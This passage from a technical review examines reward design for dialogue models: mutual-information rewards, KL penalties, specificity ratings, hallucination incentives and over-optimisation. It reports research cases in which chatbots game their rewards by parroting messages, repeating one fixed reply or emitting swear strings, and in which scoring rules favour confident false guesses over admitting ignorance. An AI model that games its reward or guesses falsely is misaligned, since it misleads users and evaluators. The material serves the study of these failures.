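The first term is the backward reward. The average of the second logarithm is the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting one, and the weight β (beta) sets its price. Since log p(S|T) equals β times the logarithm of p(S|T)^(1/β), the two terms combine into

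−β log [ q(T) / ( p(T|S) × p(S|T)^(1/β) ) ]

The product in the denominator does not sum to one over all replies. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into a proper probability distribution, q*:

q*(T) = p(T|S) × p(S|T)^(1/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

−β × (KL divergence of q from q*) + β log Z

Training cannot change Z and can only reduce the divergence, so the best possible trained model is q*, where the divergence is zero.

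This is a special case of a standard result that holds for any reward r, with exp(r/β) in place of the power of p(S|T). Korbak and colleagues present it as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a proof similar to the one above. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), the formula was already familiar in statistical physics and control theory, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

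The optimum turns out to rank replies exactly as the MMI-bidi score of Li and colleagues does. This is a deduction from the two formulas, not a finding of either line of work. The logarithm of q* is

log p(T|S) + (1/β) log p(S|T) − log Z

Multiplying by 1 − λ and setting β = (1 − λ)/λ gives

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T) + a constant

A penalty of β = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5. As β falls towards zero, λ approaches 1 and the forward term disappears. This is the case where the model learned to repeat its input. The 2015 reranker and a KL-penalised model therefore favour the same replies, but the reranker returns only its top candidate, while the trained model spreads its probability over all replies according to q*.

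The next table shows how q* would divide the probability among the three replies in the example, leaving all others aside.

| Penalty β | Equivalent λ | "I don't know" | "My name is John" | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 66% | 33% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 59% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

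"My name is John" is the most likely reply for β between about 0.07 and 1.68. Below that range the echo is most likely, and above it "I don't know" is. Each limit is the ratio of backward log-probability gained to forward log-probability lost in switching from one reply to another. Under the penalty, the new reply is more likely than the old one when this ratio is above β. Switching from "I don't know" to "My name is John" loses 0.69 nats of forward log-probability and gains 1.16 nats of backward log-probability, a ratio of 1.68. Switching from "My name is John" to the echo loses another 3.0 nats and gains only 0.21, a ratio of 0.07.

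A range like this need not exist. A short question leaves little for an echo to reveal beyond what a good answer reveals, but a long message leaves a great deal. Take some invented log-probabilities for a 20-word message:

| | Generic reply | Specific reply | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward log-probability | −5 | −20 | −45 |
| Backward log-probability | −60 | −50 | −1 |

Here, moving from the generic reply to the specific one gains 10 nats and gives up 15, a ratio of 0.67, while moving from the specific reply to the echo gains 49 nats and gives up 25, a ratio of 1.96. Any β low enough to favour the specific reply over the generic one therefore favours the echo even more. The echo scores highest when β is below about 1.5 and the generic reply scores highest above that, so the specific reply never does. Whether real messages behave like this depends on how readily the starting model copies.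 A KL penalty would stop a model from collapsing onto one reply, but it might not make a backward reward useful. Long messages may also require a direct penalty for copying, which AIM's critic could provide.

### Later attempts

Some later work took up parts of the training that the *DialoGPT* team had left open. *Refine and Imitate* (2020) describes a persuasion dialogue model trained by reinforcement learning, with a KL term that kept it close to the original model to preserve its fluency. Its rewards targeted repetition and inconsistency but did not include mutual information.

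*Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (2021) comes closer. Its system, PARTNER, starts from DialoGPT's weights and rewrites people's replies to posts on a support platform to make them more empathic. It is trained with policy gradient on a sum of rewards for empathy, fluency, coherence and mutual information. The mutual-information reward gives equal weight to the forward and backward log-probabilities, and there is no KL penalty.

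The researchers do not report parroting, which is some evidence that transformers can be trained on such a reward. It doesn't show that the forward term prevented parroting, because PARTNER edits a reply that a person has already written, and repeating a distressed person's post would probably earn little reward for empathy. The forward term may also have been weaker than it looks. The 2016 reward used the original forward model, but PARTNER's uses the language model inside the system being trained. If the reward is computed with the updated model, a system that began to copy would also raise the forward score of its copies.

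The mutual-information reward also achieved little. The researchers added it to keep replies from becoming generic, but removing it raised distinct-2 slightly, from .381 to .386, and barely changed specificity, from .9052 to .9045. The specificity measure is the similarity between the post and the reply, so an exact copy of the post would have scored highest. Clinical psychology students preferred the full system for empathy about 55% of the time over versions that lacked either the coherence or the mutual-information reward.

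## What specific replies cost in sense and honest uncertainty

A mutual-information score is a single number, so it cannot show whether a reply became more interesting but less sensible or less true. Two studies had people rate qualities like these separately. Neither tested a mutual-information score, but both measured how people judge specific and generic replies.

### Turning specificity up and down

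In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) varied four features of a chatbot's replies: specificity, repetition, question-asking and relatedness to the other person's last message. The bot was a recurrent network trained on Twitter and then on PersonaChat, a set of conversations in which two strangers play invented characters and get to know each other. More than 100 crowd workers chatted with each of 28 versions for six turns, then rated that version from 1 to 4 on qualities such as interest, sense, fluency and engagement (how much they enjoyed the conversation).

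See and colleagues measured specificity by the rarity of a reply's words, from 0 for the most common word to 1 for the rarest. One of their two control methods, weighted decoding, changes the search and leaves the trained model alone. Each new word adds

log p(word | conversation, earlier words) + weight × rarity of the word

to the score of the reply. A positive weight favours rare words and a negative weight favours common ones.

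Weighting words by rarity roughly resembles MMI-antiLM. Rarity is a rescaled version of −log(share of replies that contain the word), so a positive weight subtracts a multiple of the word's log frequency, while MMI-antiLM subtracts the word's log-probability under a language model. Neither penalty depends on the message. Because the similarity is in the formulas, the ratings below suggest what a mutual-information score might do but do not measure it.

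When someone mentioned studying law, the bot replied "That sounds like a lot of fun!" at a weight of 0. At a weight of 3, it added "How long have you been studying?" At 7, it replied "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it produced mostly unrelated foreign words.

| Weight | Word rarity | Interest | Sense | Fluency | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | .111 | 2.35 | 3.28 | 3.19 | 2.41 |
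| −4 | .150 | 2.62 | 3.52 | 3.37 | 2.76 |
| 0 | .177 | 2.84 | 3.58 | 3.53 | 2.82 |
| 4 | .212 | 2.94 | 3.54 | 3.45 | 2.96 |
| 6 | .255 | 2.93 | 3.41 | 3.34 | 2.91 |
| 8 | .404 | 2.49 | 2.87 | 2.54 | 2.39 |
| People | .212 | 2.92 | 3.68 | 3.36 | 3.04 |

(The ratings include a statistical correction for strict and lenient workers. The word rarity for people comes from the PersonaChat data.)

Engagement peaked at a weight of 4, where the bot's words were about as rare as those people use. Each rating has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the gain of 0.14 over a weight of 0 could be chance, as could the slight drop in sense. The collapse at a weight of 8 is far too large to be chance. Extremely generic replies also made less sense, partly because the bot repeated itself within a single reply.

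See and colleagues got a much stronger result when they asked a narrower question. They showed crowd workers pairs of finished conversations and asked only which bot was more interesting. The workers chose the bot with a weight of 4 over the one with a weight of 0 in 75.5% of comparisons, and the bot with a weight of 6 in 84.1%. Testing only interest would therefore have favored a weight of 6, although people who had chatted with the bots rated that one slightly lower for sense and engagement than the bot at 4. Li and colleagues asked a similarly narrow question in 2015, when they told judges to prefer specific replies.

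The other control method, conditional training, sorts the training replies into ten groups by word rarity and trains the model to write a reply for a given group. The model learns only from replies that people wrote, and its outputs stayed well formed even at the rarest settings. Its reply to the law student was "That sounds like a rewarding career!" But conditional training produced smaller gains. Workers found the version with human-like word rarity more interesting than the uncontrolled one in only 56.2% of comparisons. Questions appeared in 17% of this version's replies, compared with 50% for the uncontrolled one, which may have made it less engaging.

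### Repetition, questions and relatedness

Reducing repetition raised engagement from 2.29 to 2.82, nearly four times the gain from raising specificity. With ordinary beam search, 47% of the two-word sequences in the bot's replies had already appeared in its earlier turns, compared with 5% for people. See and colleagues penalized any word that would complete such a repeat and blocked the bot from reusing its own content words. Every version in the table above includes this control.

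See and colleagues used conditional training to control how often the bot asked questions, with eleven settings for the share of replies that contain a question mark. The most engaging version asked a question in 66% of its replies and scored 2.99, close to the 3.04 for people, who asked one in 29% of theirs. Even when the bot asked a question in nearly every reply, only 11.9% of workers thought it asked too many. The researchers caution that people may be less patient when the task isn't to get acquainted.

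Relatedness is the control closest to what a backward model rewards. The search favoured words similar in meaning to the other person's last message. At first this made the bot repeat that message, so See and colleagues blocked two-word sequences the person had already used.

| Weight on relatedness | Similarity to the message | Listening | Sense | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .14 | 3.21 | 3.70 | 2.97 |
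| 5 | .44 | 3.13 | 3.41 | 2.83 |
| 10 | .67 | 2.90 | 3.12 | 2.42 |
| 13 | .73 | 2.49 | 2.63 | 2.06 |

Crowd workers rated the bot a worse listener as its replies became more similar to the user's message. At a weight of 11, the bot was asked whether it often went for coffee and replied, "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." A backward model would probably score this reply highly, because the list of drinks suggests that the question was about coffee. See and colleagues had expected a weight of 5 to help, because it made the bot less likely to ignore the user in 100 examples they labelled themselves. They suggest that crowd workers are less tolerant of slight nonsense than researchers are, and more tolerant of generic replies.

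### Sensibleness and specificity

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, by having five crowd workers label each reply for sense and specificity. The workers first decided whether the reply made sense in context, and were told to answer no if anything seemed "confusing, illogical, out of context, or factually wrong". If it made sense, they then decided whether it was specific; otherwise it automatically counted as not specific. After "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, while a reply about Roger Federer is both. The final score is the average of the percentage of replies labeled sensible and the percentage labeled specific.

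To show why sensibleness alone is not enough, the team built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". They compared it with other systems on 1,477 fixed conversation openings.

| System | Sensible | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 69% | 82% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |

GenericBot beats DialoGPT on sensibleness alone. Adiwardana and colleagues ran DialoGPT without the backward-model reranking that judges had preferred in 2019, because its developers had not released that model. GenericBot comes last on specificity because "I don't know" never counts as specific, even when a bot is admitting that it lacks the answer rather than dodging an easy question. People's replies were specific only 69% of the time, which the team attributes partly to a momentary lack of ideas, interest or knowledge.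 A bot could therefore score higher than people on specificity by never admitting ignorance.

The average gives a sensible "I don't know" half a point and a sensible, specific reply a full point. If "I don't know" passes as sensible 70% of the time, as GenericBot's replies do, it scores 0.35 on average. A bot trained to maximise this score would then do best to make a specific guess whenever the guess has more than a 35% chance of passing as sensible.

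A reply can also be rated sensible without being true. In one test conversation, a speaker names Fiji as a favourite island, and Meena replies that it has been there once and found it the most beautiful place it has ever been. The workers labelled this reply sensible and specific, the highest possible score, although a program cannot have visited Fiji. When asked for its own favourite island, GenericBot replied "I don't know" and scored half a point. The workers did not make a mistake, because Adiwardana and colleagues designed the average to measure how human a reply seems. They also note that the test conversations leave out factual questions, such as how fast a cheetah runs, and suggest rating factual correctness separately in future.

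Meena's results show that replies can become more specific without making less sense when the model improves. In free conversation with crowd workers, Meena's sensibleness and specificity scores averaged 72%, or 79% with better sampling and a filter against repetition, compared with 86% for people and 48% for DialoGPT. The team trained Meena only by likelihood. For each reply, the system drew 20 random samples and sent the one with the highest forward probability, without using a backward model. Across versions of Meena, sensibleness and specificity both rose as the model became better at predicting human replies. See and colleagues, by contrast, kept the model fixed and changed the search to favour rarer words.

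### Why "Twenty-eight" beats "I don't know"

Li and colleagues' 2015 baseline answered "How old are you?" with "I don't know". With mutual information, the top candidate was "Twenty-eight", followed by a list that included "Twenty-four", "Five", "15" and "Eight". These cannot all be right. Both parts of the score, log p(T|S) and log p(S|T), measure which messages and replies occur together in film subtitles, not the speaker's actual age.

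The baseline model gave the reply "I don't know" to many questions, so the reply was not an honest admission of ignorance. But a mutual-information score can also remove "I don't know" when it reflects real ignorance, and in those cases the loss of honesty matters.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely messages, one of which asks when the local town hall was built. Of the people asked, 90% say "I don't know", 6% say 1890, which is wrong, and 4% say 1905, which is right. Nobody gives either date in reply to any other message, and "I don't know" makes up 40% of all replies.

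| | "I don't know" | "1890" (wrong) | "1905" (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward probability | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Backward probability | 0.00225 | 1 | 1 |
| Score at λ = 0 | −0.11 | −2.81 | −3.22 |
| Score at λ = 0.5 | −3.10 | −1.41 | −1.61 |

At λ = 0.5 the wrong date scores highest, although nine people in ten said they didn't know. It overtakes "I don't know" once λ exceeds about 0.31. The backward term is the same for both dates, because each identifies the question perfectly, so their ranking depends on the forward term, which is higher for the more common date. The right date therefore outscores the wrong one only when more people in the data give it.

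This is an inference from the formula. Judges in the mutual-information experiments from 2015 to 2019 rated qualities such as relevance, informativeness and human-likeness, but nobody reported how many of the specific replies were false.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a related argument about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that large language models produce. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

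Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and it will make some errors even if the text contains none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned one cannot work it out from others. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always outputs "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be very bad at imitating the text.

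The second stage should teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to do so because developers optimise models for benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Even a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

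The researchers themselves call the proof trivial. It shows what right-or-wrong grading rewards, but not how much such grading contributes to hallucination in real models. Measuring that would require training models under different grading rules. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses the argument alongside two others. One is a 2024 proof that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. That proof counts any departure from the correct output as a hallucination, whereas Kalai and colleagues do not count "I don't know" as an error, so it is compatible with the point that a model can avoid errors by always outputting "I don't know". The other argument attributes hallucination to training on human ratings, because raters prefer replies that agree with them.

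Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (For a target of 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

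The table compares how four scoring rules treat a reply. The mutual-information scores are those for the town hall at λ = 0.5.

| Rule | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence target of 0.9 | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| Average of sensibleness and specificity | 1 | 0 if workers notice the error, otherwise 1 | 0.5 if sensible |
| Mutual information | −1.61 | −1.41 | −3.10 |

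A mutual-information score is in one respect a worse incentive than right-or-wrong grading, which favours a guess only because it might be right. The score can favour a specific answer even when that answer is certain to be wrong.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) turns a rule like the confidence target into a training reward. The model gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer that developers can set to suit the task. With a penalty of 1, answering raises the expected reward only when the model is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 100, the paper's suggestion for medical diagnosis, the threshold rises to 99%. But the reward requires a known right answer, which most casual conversation lacks.

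### How reward models treat uncertainty

Developers also train language models with reward models, which learn from human preferences to score replies. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument about guessing to reward models, stating that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit this bias.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how five reward models treat hedging. For questions with known answers, they scored each answer in a direct form ("The answer is…") and a hedged form ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think…"). A good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

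All five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a language model on such rewards would encourage it to sound certain whether or not it was right.

The test covers hedged answers but not a plain "I don't know", which can't be scored as right or wrong. Graders can score that reply separately. For example, a rating prompt in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives "I don't know" 3 points out of 5 for honesty and a confident, entirely wrong answer 1 point.

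Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. They compared a model's internal activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed on average, and completely removed the component along that direction before the model computed its score. Afterwards, a reward model preferred direct answers on questions where it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly and hedged answers where it had ranked them wrongly.

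## Other automatic scores used as dialogue rewards

Experiments with other rewards suggest that parroting is one example of what happens when a model trains on any imperfect score, rather than a problem peculiar to mutual information. Some of these experiments also ended in copying, and others ended in the opposite failure, where the model gives the same reply to every message.

### A trained quality metric as the reward

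A trained metric is a neural network that scores the quality of a candidate reply in a conversation. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) tested six such metrics by using each as the reward for training Blenderbot, an open-domain chatbot. They trained it by policy gradient, with a second network to estimate the baseline. This training should improve the replies unless the metric is flawed, in which case the chatbot should learn to produce whatever earns a high score.

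Three of the scores belong to a metric called USR. USR Ret comes from a retrieval model, USR MLM from a language model, and USR Full combines the two. The other three are MAUDE, ATT and BlenderLM, which comes from Blenderbot's own language model. Deriu and colleagues trained the chatbot ten times for each pairing of a score with one of three sets of conversations, then examined the run in each pairing that earned the highest reward. All 18 of these runs had collapsed. In 13 the chatbot always gave the same reply, in three it copied parts of the conversation, and in two it filled a fixed template with words from the conversation.

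When trained on DailyDialog with MAUDE as the reward, the chatbot answered 99% of the test conversations with "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" In one, a speaker had just mentioned a meeting about a decision from his superior, and the reply still scored 0.99. The table gives average scores on DailyDialog and each metric's correlation with human ratings of ordinary replies.

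| Metric | Untrained Blenderbot | People | Copying the conversation | Trained chatbot | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR Ret | 0.440 | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.998 (copies) | 0.56 |
| USR MLM | 0.426 | 0.409 | 0.811 | 0.505 (fixed reply) | 0.14 |
| USR Full | 4.951 | 7.904 | 9.429 | 7.091 (template) | 0.56 |
| ATT | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.435 (fixed reply) | 0.15 |
| MAUDE | 0.664 | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.985 (fixed reply) | 0.21 |
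| BlenderLM | 0.096 | 0.183 | 0.233 | 0.239 (fixed reply) | 0.20 |

A metric could agree with human judges and still reward copying. USR Ret had one of the highest correlations with human judgments, yet copying earned an almost perfect score on it. The correlations are based on replies by people and ordinary chatbots, which rarely copy whole turns, so they show little about how a metric scores a copy.

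ATT comes from adversarial training, as AIM's critic does, and it was the only metric that consistently scored copies below human replies. But Deriu and colleagues kept it fixed while they trained the chatbot. The chatbot ended up producing strings of exclamation marks, asterisks and swear words, which ATT scored hundreds of times higher than human replies.

The chatbot did not always find the best exploit. On USR MLM it converged on a reply that scored 0.505, although copying would have scored 0.811. This looks like a local optimum, unlike the parroting in *DialoGPT*.

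Deriu and colleagues selected the highest-scoring run of every ten, so their results are better evidence of how badly these metrics can fail than of how often they fail. The label "fixed reply" is also loose. With BlenderLM on PersonaChat, the most common reply made up only 1% of the outputs, and the team classified the run by inspecting it. They conclude that there are "no known remedies", but the training procedure they describe includes neither a likelihood term nor a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't test the usual remedies.

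### Ignoring the message and copying it

The fixed reply and the copy are opposite failures. The table compares the MAUDE and USR Ret runs on DailyDialog.

| | Fixed reply (MAUDE) | Copying (USR Ret) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are the most common reply | 99% | 0% |
| Distinct-1 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| BLEU overlap with the conversation (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Mutual information with the message | close to zero | high |

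A mutual-information reward would discourage the question about the car but favour the copy. A reward for variety would do the same, because copies are as varied as the messages they repeat. In both failures, the person learns nothing from the reply.

The same metric can lead to both copying and fixed replies. On PersonaChat, using USR Ret as the reward led to a fixed reply about loving music, which scored 0.977, compared with 0.925 for copying. Which failure occurs therefore depends on the data and on what the model happens to sample, as well as on the kind of score.

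### A reward for uncommon words

Niu and Bansal (2020), in *AVGOUT*, rewarded variety directly. Their score uses the probabilities that the dialogue model assigns to every word in its vocabulary. After each batch of training examples, they average these probabilities over all positions in the replies, which gives a vector D′. They then update a running average D:

D ← 0.01 × D′ + 0.99 × D

A word has a high value in D if the model has recently tended to favour it. The list of dull words therefore changes during training, unlike the fixed list in the 2016 conversation reward. If the model starts to overuse a rare word, the word's value in D rises and the reward for using it falls.

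For a sampled reply, the reward is

1 − (sum of the D values of its words) / (number of different words)

In Niu and Bansal's example, four different words have values of 0.05, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, so the reward is 1 − 0.36/4 = 0.91. Repeating the second word would raise the sum to 0.56 while the number of different words stayed at four, and the reward would fall to 0.86.

They tested this reward with policy gradient, alongside ordinary likelihood training, and compared it with two methods that do not use reinforcement learning. MinAvgOut adds the overlap between D and D′ to the training loss. This overlap depends on the probabilities rather than on sampled words. Label fine-tuning (LFT) attaches a number to each training message measuring how varied the human reply is, so developers can later request a chosen level of variety.

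The data were technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Niu and Bansal measured relevance by F1, which scored how well the technical verbs (activities) or technical nouns (entities) in the generated replies matched those in the human replies. Crowd workers rated the replies for plausibility and richness of content, with 100 annotations per model.

| Model | Activity F1 | Entity F1 | Distinct-2 | Plausibility | Richness |
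|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood baseline | 3.30 | 1.81 | .0298 | 3.46 | 2.62 |
| Maximum mutual information | 5.17 | 3.11 | .0312 | 3.57 | 2.92 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.80 | 3.62 | .0354 | 3.61 | 2.88 |
| MinAvgOut | 6.83 | 4.77 | .0507 | 3.62 | 3.34 |
| LFT | 7.55 | 5.05 | .0301 | 3.83 | 3.47 |
| MinAvgOut with reinforcement learning | 8.05 | 5.47 | .0442 | 3.67 | 3.23 |

Reinforcement learning by itself was the weakest of the new methods on relevance and in the human ratings. In the human ratings, it roughly tied with maximum mutual information. Niu and Bansal state that all their models had significantly higher F1 than VHRED, a recurrent model with a random component. But VHRED's activity F1 was 5.94, higher than the reinforcement learning model's 5.80.

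Relevance rose with variety, which is surprising because the reward does not depend on the message. Niu and Bansal attribute this to more varied replies containing more details related to the conversation. The relevance measure may also contribute, since "what do you mean?" contains no technical terms and scores zero, while a reply with several has some chance of a match. The likelihood term, which trains the model on real replies, probably kept the technical terms appropriate.

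The models still tended to exploit a weakness in the score by producing misspelled words, which are rarer than correctly spelled ones. When someone explained that an error concerned disk partitions, the reinforcement-learning model replied "thanks for the tip", which is sensible but very generic.

### Rewards for coherence

A coherence reward depends on the message as well as the reply. *Reinforcing Coherence for Sequence to Sequence Model in Dialogue Generation* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2018) tested four such rewards on recurrent networks. One was the cosine similarity between the average word vectors of the message and the reply. Two others came from networks trained in advance to rank a real reply above random ones.

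The fourth used dual learning, in which two models train each other. The first model writes a reply to a message, and its reward is log p(S|T) under the second, a backward model. The second model also writes messages for real replies, and its reward is the log-probability that the first model assigns to the real reply given the generated message. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version with a fixed backward model.

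On posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, human judges gave the dual-learning replies an average grade of 3.30 out of 5. The average was 3.20 when the reward came from the fixed backward model, between 3.08 and 3.21 for the other three rewards, and 2.78 for likelihood training. The grades on film subtitles followed a similar pattern. However, a reply had to be strongly related to the message to get a 4 or 5, so the grades partly measured what the rewards encouraged.

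Zhang and colleagues do not report a collapse into parroting, even when the backward probability was the only reward. This gives some support to the *DialoGPT* team's suggestion that recurrent networks are less prone to it. But dual learning raised BLEU on Weibo only from 2.894 to 2.925 and lowered perplexity slightly, so training may not have changed the model much.

The results showed signs of the same weakness. A model trained with MatchPyramid, a network that can detect shared keywords, answered a post about a dunk by the basketball player Dwyane Wade with "Wade, Wade, Wade", which the team lists among its interesting replies. The team justified the cosine reward by showing that similarity rises with human grades, but they left out exact copies because a copy has perfect similarity and would probably get a poor grade. Even without copies, ungrammatical or illogical replies were about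 as similar to their messages (60.2%) as fluent but weakly related ones (60.3%).

### Lowering the probability of unwanted patterns

Unlikelihood training penalises a known fault instead of rewarding a general quality. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don’t Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, added a second term to the ordinary likelihood loss. For each unwanted word, it is

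−log(1 − p(word | conversation, earlier words))

The term is 2.3 when the model gives the word a probability of 0.9 and 0.01 when the probability is 0.01. A weight α sets the term's importance relative to likelihood. Because the formula uses the word's probability directly, training does not need policy gradient.

To reduce copying, the loss penalises words in the model's generated reply that are part of a sequence already used in the conversation. On persona-based chats, the share of copied sequences fell from 11.3% to 3.3%, compared with 2.2% for people. Perplexity rose from 11.4 to 11.8, and F1, which measures word overlap with human replies, fell from .199 to .194. On chats that draw on Wikipedia, copying fell from 44.1% to 22.9%, still above the human rate of 16.0%.

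Another version targets overused words. It compares how often the model and people use each word and applies a weight of

(model's rate) × log(model's rate / people's rate)

If the model uses a word 6% of the time and people use it 3% of the time, the weight is 0.04, and it falls to zero once the model's rate drops to 3%. The reward for uncommon words has no such stopping point, so it can push the model on to misspellings.

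| Model | Share of words from the frequent group | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40.0% | – | – |
| Likelihood baseline | 49.1% | 11.4 | .199 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 10 | 45.9% | 11.9 | .201 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 100 | 43.0% | 12.5 | .190 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 1,000 | 39.9% | 14.4 | .174 |

Judges who compared whole conversations significantly preferred the models at α = 10 and α = 100 to the baseline. They showed no significant preference for the model at α = 1,000, even though it matched the human rate most closely, so matching one human statistic is not enough to make judges prefer a model.

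The same loss can penalise other faults if researchers have labelled examples of them. After training on examples of contradictory sentences, the model assigned a neutral sentence a higher probability than a contradictory one in 78% of cases, up from 18%. Unlikelihood training seems a good complement to a mutual-information reward because it can penalise copying directly, though Li and colleagues did not combine the two. But someone has to specify the fault. For example, a penalty on exact sequences would only partly apply to a model that changes "you" to "I" as it copies, as some of Deriu and colleagues' chatbots did.

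### The curve of over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where doing so improves the quality people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement of it, on language models that follow instructions. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preference labels, then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

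The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

- best-of-n selection: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

α and β are fitted constants. A larger α means a greater gain from optimisation, and a larger β means an earlier decline. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Selection rarely gets that far. If the peak came at 4 nats, reaching it would take about 150 samples, and losing the whole gain would take about 24 million. Under the second formula, the whole gain disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence, which continued training can reach.

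Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on, for which its scores are no longer reliable. The question about the car fits this description, because few training conversations would contain the same reply to every message. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

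The 2022 experiments left open how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer this with an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, p the share of possible replies that suit a given prompt, and σ the spread in their quality. M comparisons provide information about at most 2M replies, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 log N) above average. Beyond roughly K = log(pM), the comparisons provide no new information for further optimisation. The safe KL budget grows very slowly with M. Ignoring constants, 500 times as much data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the possible gain by about 40%.

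In their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the square root of log M fit the results well, though log M fit about equally well for the smallest proxy. They used selection and a mathematical approximation to KL-penalised training instead of training a model on the reward. The result also assumes that the proxy learned from preferences. A backward model learns from conversations, so more data may improve its predictions of the message without adding information about which replies people like.

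### Safeguards with evidence in dialogue

Combining several rewards has fairly direct support in dialogue. In *Learning as Conversation*, for example, neither coverage nor coherence was enough as the only reward. But the combined rewards need to have different weaknesses. USR Full combines two scores that both favour copying, and replies copied from the conversation scored higher than human replies on all three datasets.

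The evidence for updating the metric during training is less direct. AIM's critic kept learning, and its developers did not report parroting, whereas the fixed ATT metric failed badly. But the critic was not AIM's only safeguard. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the final gold score, but they did not test this.

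Evidence on the KL penalty is mixed, and most of it comes from outside open-ended dialogue. In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the best result. They warn that other training settings might change this. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the gold score rose consistently under a KL penalty only when the model stayed close to its starting point. The persuasion model in *Refine and Imitate* had a KL term, but its rewards did not measure overall quality.

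Early stopping follows naturally from a curve that rises and falls, and newer models still show such curves. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models with language models as judges. One writer's gold rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460, even though the training method includes a restraint towards the starting model. The judge's accuracy was a poor guide to its value as a reward. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed more often with the gold model on fixed pairs of stories, but in seven of eight matched settings they produced writers with a lower peak than judges that gave only a verdict. (The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the reasoning may not be the cause.)

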